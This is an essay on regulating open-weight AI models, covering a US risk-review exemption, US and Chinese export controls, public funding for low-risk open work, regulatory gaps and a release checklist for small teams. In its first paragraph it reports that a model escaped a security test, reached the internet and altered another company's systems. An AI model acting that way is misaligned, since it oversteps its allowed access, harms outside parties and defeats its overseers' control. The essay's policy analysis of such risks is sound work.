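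*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives an example of what the exemption for open-weight models could mean. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the framework, the government would not review version 1.2, even though its weights could not be recalled once published.

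Testers can remove an open model's safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the objection that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. It is a stronger answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too.

The exemption also does not help low-risk releases. A test of hacking ability would never have selected a weather model or a spam filter, so the exemption benefits only open-weight models that are good at hacking.

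### Export controls

US export controls also treat open and closed weights differently. A January 2025 rule required companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post, notes that it excluded published weights. A developer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 but never repealed it, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

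In June 2026 the department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. No government could have brought about such a shutdown if the models' weights had been public, so Khawam thinks export controls have to work at other points.

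The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes draft Chinese export controls covering 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict exports of core technology, including weights, for models that are trained on sensitive data and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten. Open-source technology that is already public would be exempt, and other open-source exports could get automatic licences.

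The rules are not final, but exporters have had to register such transfers since 16 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). ChinaTalk adds that what counts as an export is less clear for a model than for a physical product. If officials apply the rules strictly, the largest Chinese models may stop appearing as free downloads, while small and narrow ones continue as before.

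### Paying for low-risk work

An exemption lets people publish a dataset or a security tool but doesn't pay them to make it. Public bodies and charities have tried several ways to fund this work.

| Measure | Example | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Time on a French supercomputer for BLOOM, a multilingual language model | About €3 million | A 176-billion-parameter model, published in 2022 |
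| Grants | US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, to the Allen Institute for AI | $152 million | A five-year project, begun in 2025, to build fully open models for science |
| Prizes | SafeBench, a contest for safety benchmarks | $250,000 | Eight winning benchmarks in 2025 |
| Maintenance | Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency | About €23 million by late 2024 | Work on some 60 open-source projects |
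| Shared data | Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures | About $20 billion to recreate | Training data for DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

Funding shared scientific data has perhaps the best record. The weather-forecasting model GraphCast, for instance, was trained on weather records that the EU pays for and gives away. Funding maintenance is also good value, because a security tool that nobody updates soon stops finding new flaws. DARPA paid for such upkeep when it followed its prizes with bonuses for putting the finalists' systems to use.

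Funders still have to check whether the work they pay for could be misused. Cybench, a SafeBench winner, is a set of hacking tasks that people can use to train models as well as test them. Public compute carries a similar risk if a developer uses it to train a strong general model.

The US government is steering some grant money towards companies that use AI to find software flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. California's frontier law provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but legislators have to fund it separately.

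Governments can also support open tools by buying them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* points out that public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. It recommends that they favour European open-weight models in areas such as cybersecurity and health care, and that they prefer a product with published safety tests over an equally capable one without them. It also proposes giving open projects priority on public AI computers.

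However, the think tank opposes making open models compulsory, because closed ones will often be better and a poor public service would discredit the policy. It also notes that Europe spends much more on computing and model training than on protecting society from misuse. To show the value of openness, it cites a European Commission study in which companies invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018 and the European economy gained €65 billion to €95 billion. That study covered software in general, so it is weak evidence about AI.

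### Where the rules fail

Paperwork is hardest on small teams. A large company can have lawyers write its copyright policy and data summary, while a university group may have to ask a doctoral student. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the AI Act's simpler paperwork for small companies to firms with up to 750 employees, but this doesn't help a group with no administrative staff. Standard forms would help more, especially if a funder or hosting site filled in the parts that are the same for every project.

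Exemptions also give companies an incentive to mislabel their products. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned in 2024 that the AI Act gave companies a reason to call their models open while revealing little about them. If a law exempted narrow models, a company could similarly describe a general model as a customer service tool. Regulators can make this harder by asking where the weights came from and how easily the model learns unrelated tasks, instead of relying on the product description.

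The most serious gap in national rules is that they don't stop releases abroad. MacCarthy would ban models that fail a safety review and enforce the ban through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon. Ordinary businesses would stop using such models, but a determined attacker could still get a copy from abroad. MacCarthy recognises this and wants the United States to seek an agreement with China.

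A ban on all Chinese models would be much worse, because it would also remove harmless ones. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* quotes a July 2026 letter signed by the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies. Nearly half the founders in its survey used open-weight models in their products. The Atlantic Council wants governments to punish misuse instead of restricting the models. That works for fraud if the police can find the offender, but punishment after a pandemic would come too late.

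The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that US officials have also considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Disclosure might reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers, but criminals would not comply with the requirement.

### A release review for a small project

Most small projects will never come under these laws, so they need their own way to catch the occasional dangerous release. For a harmless subject, a review can take an afternoon:

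1. List every file in the release, including logs and example outputs, and record which model any weights came from.
2. Describe the worst thing someone could do with a perfect version of the artefact. If that is not serious, skip to step 5.
3. Compare the artefact with what people can already do, both with current open models and without modern AI.
4. Try to misuse it for a day or two. Fine-tune it cheaply, connect it to a strong open-weight model and test everything it can produce, not just what it is meant to produce.
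5. Check for personal data and for licences that forbid publication.
6. Write a dated page that sets out the decision and the assumptions behind it.

Suppose researchers have built a model that identifies crop diseases from photographs of leaves. If they trained it from scratch, they can stop worrying about misuse at step 2. If they fine-tuned a public model, releasing it adds little to what people can already download. But if they fine-tuned an unreleased general model lent by a company, they should not publish the weights without the company's agreement and a full assessment of the company's general model.

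Someone who did not build the artefact should decide whether to release it, because the people who built it want to publish. A colleague from another group is enough for the crop model. For work on biology or hacking, the team needs an outside specialist with the power to delay the release. If the reviewers disagree about one part, such as a set of working exploits, the team can withhold that part and publish the rest.

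The team should repeat the review before each new version, whenever it changes the underlying model or adds a new kind of output, and when someone reports misuse or a much stronger open-weight model appears. A review after publication can still keep the team from releasing a more dangerous version, and the team can use the findings to warn others who are building something similar.
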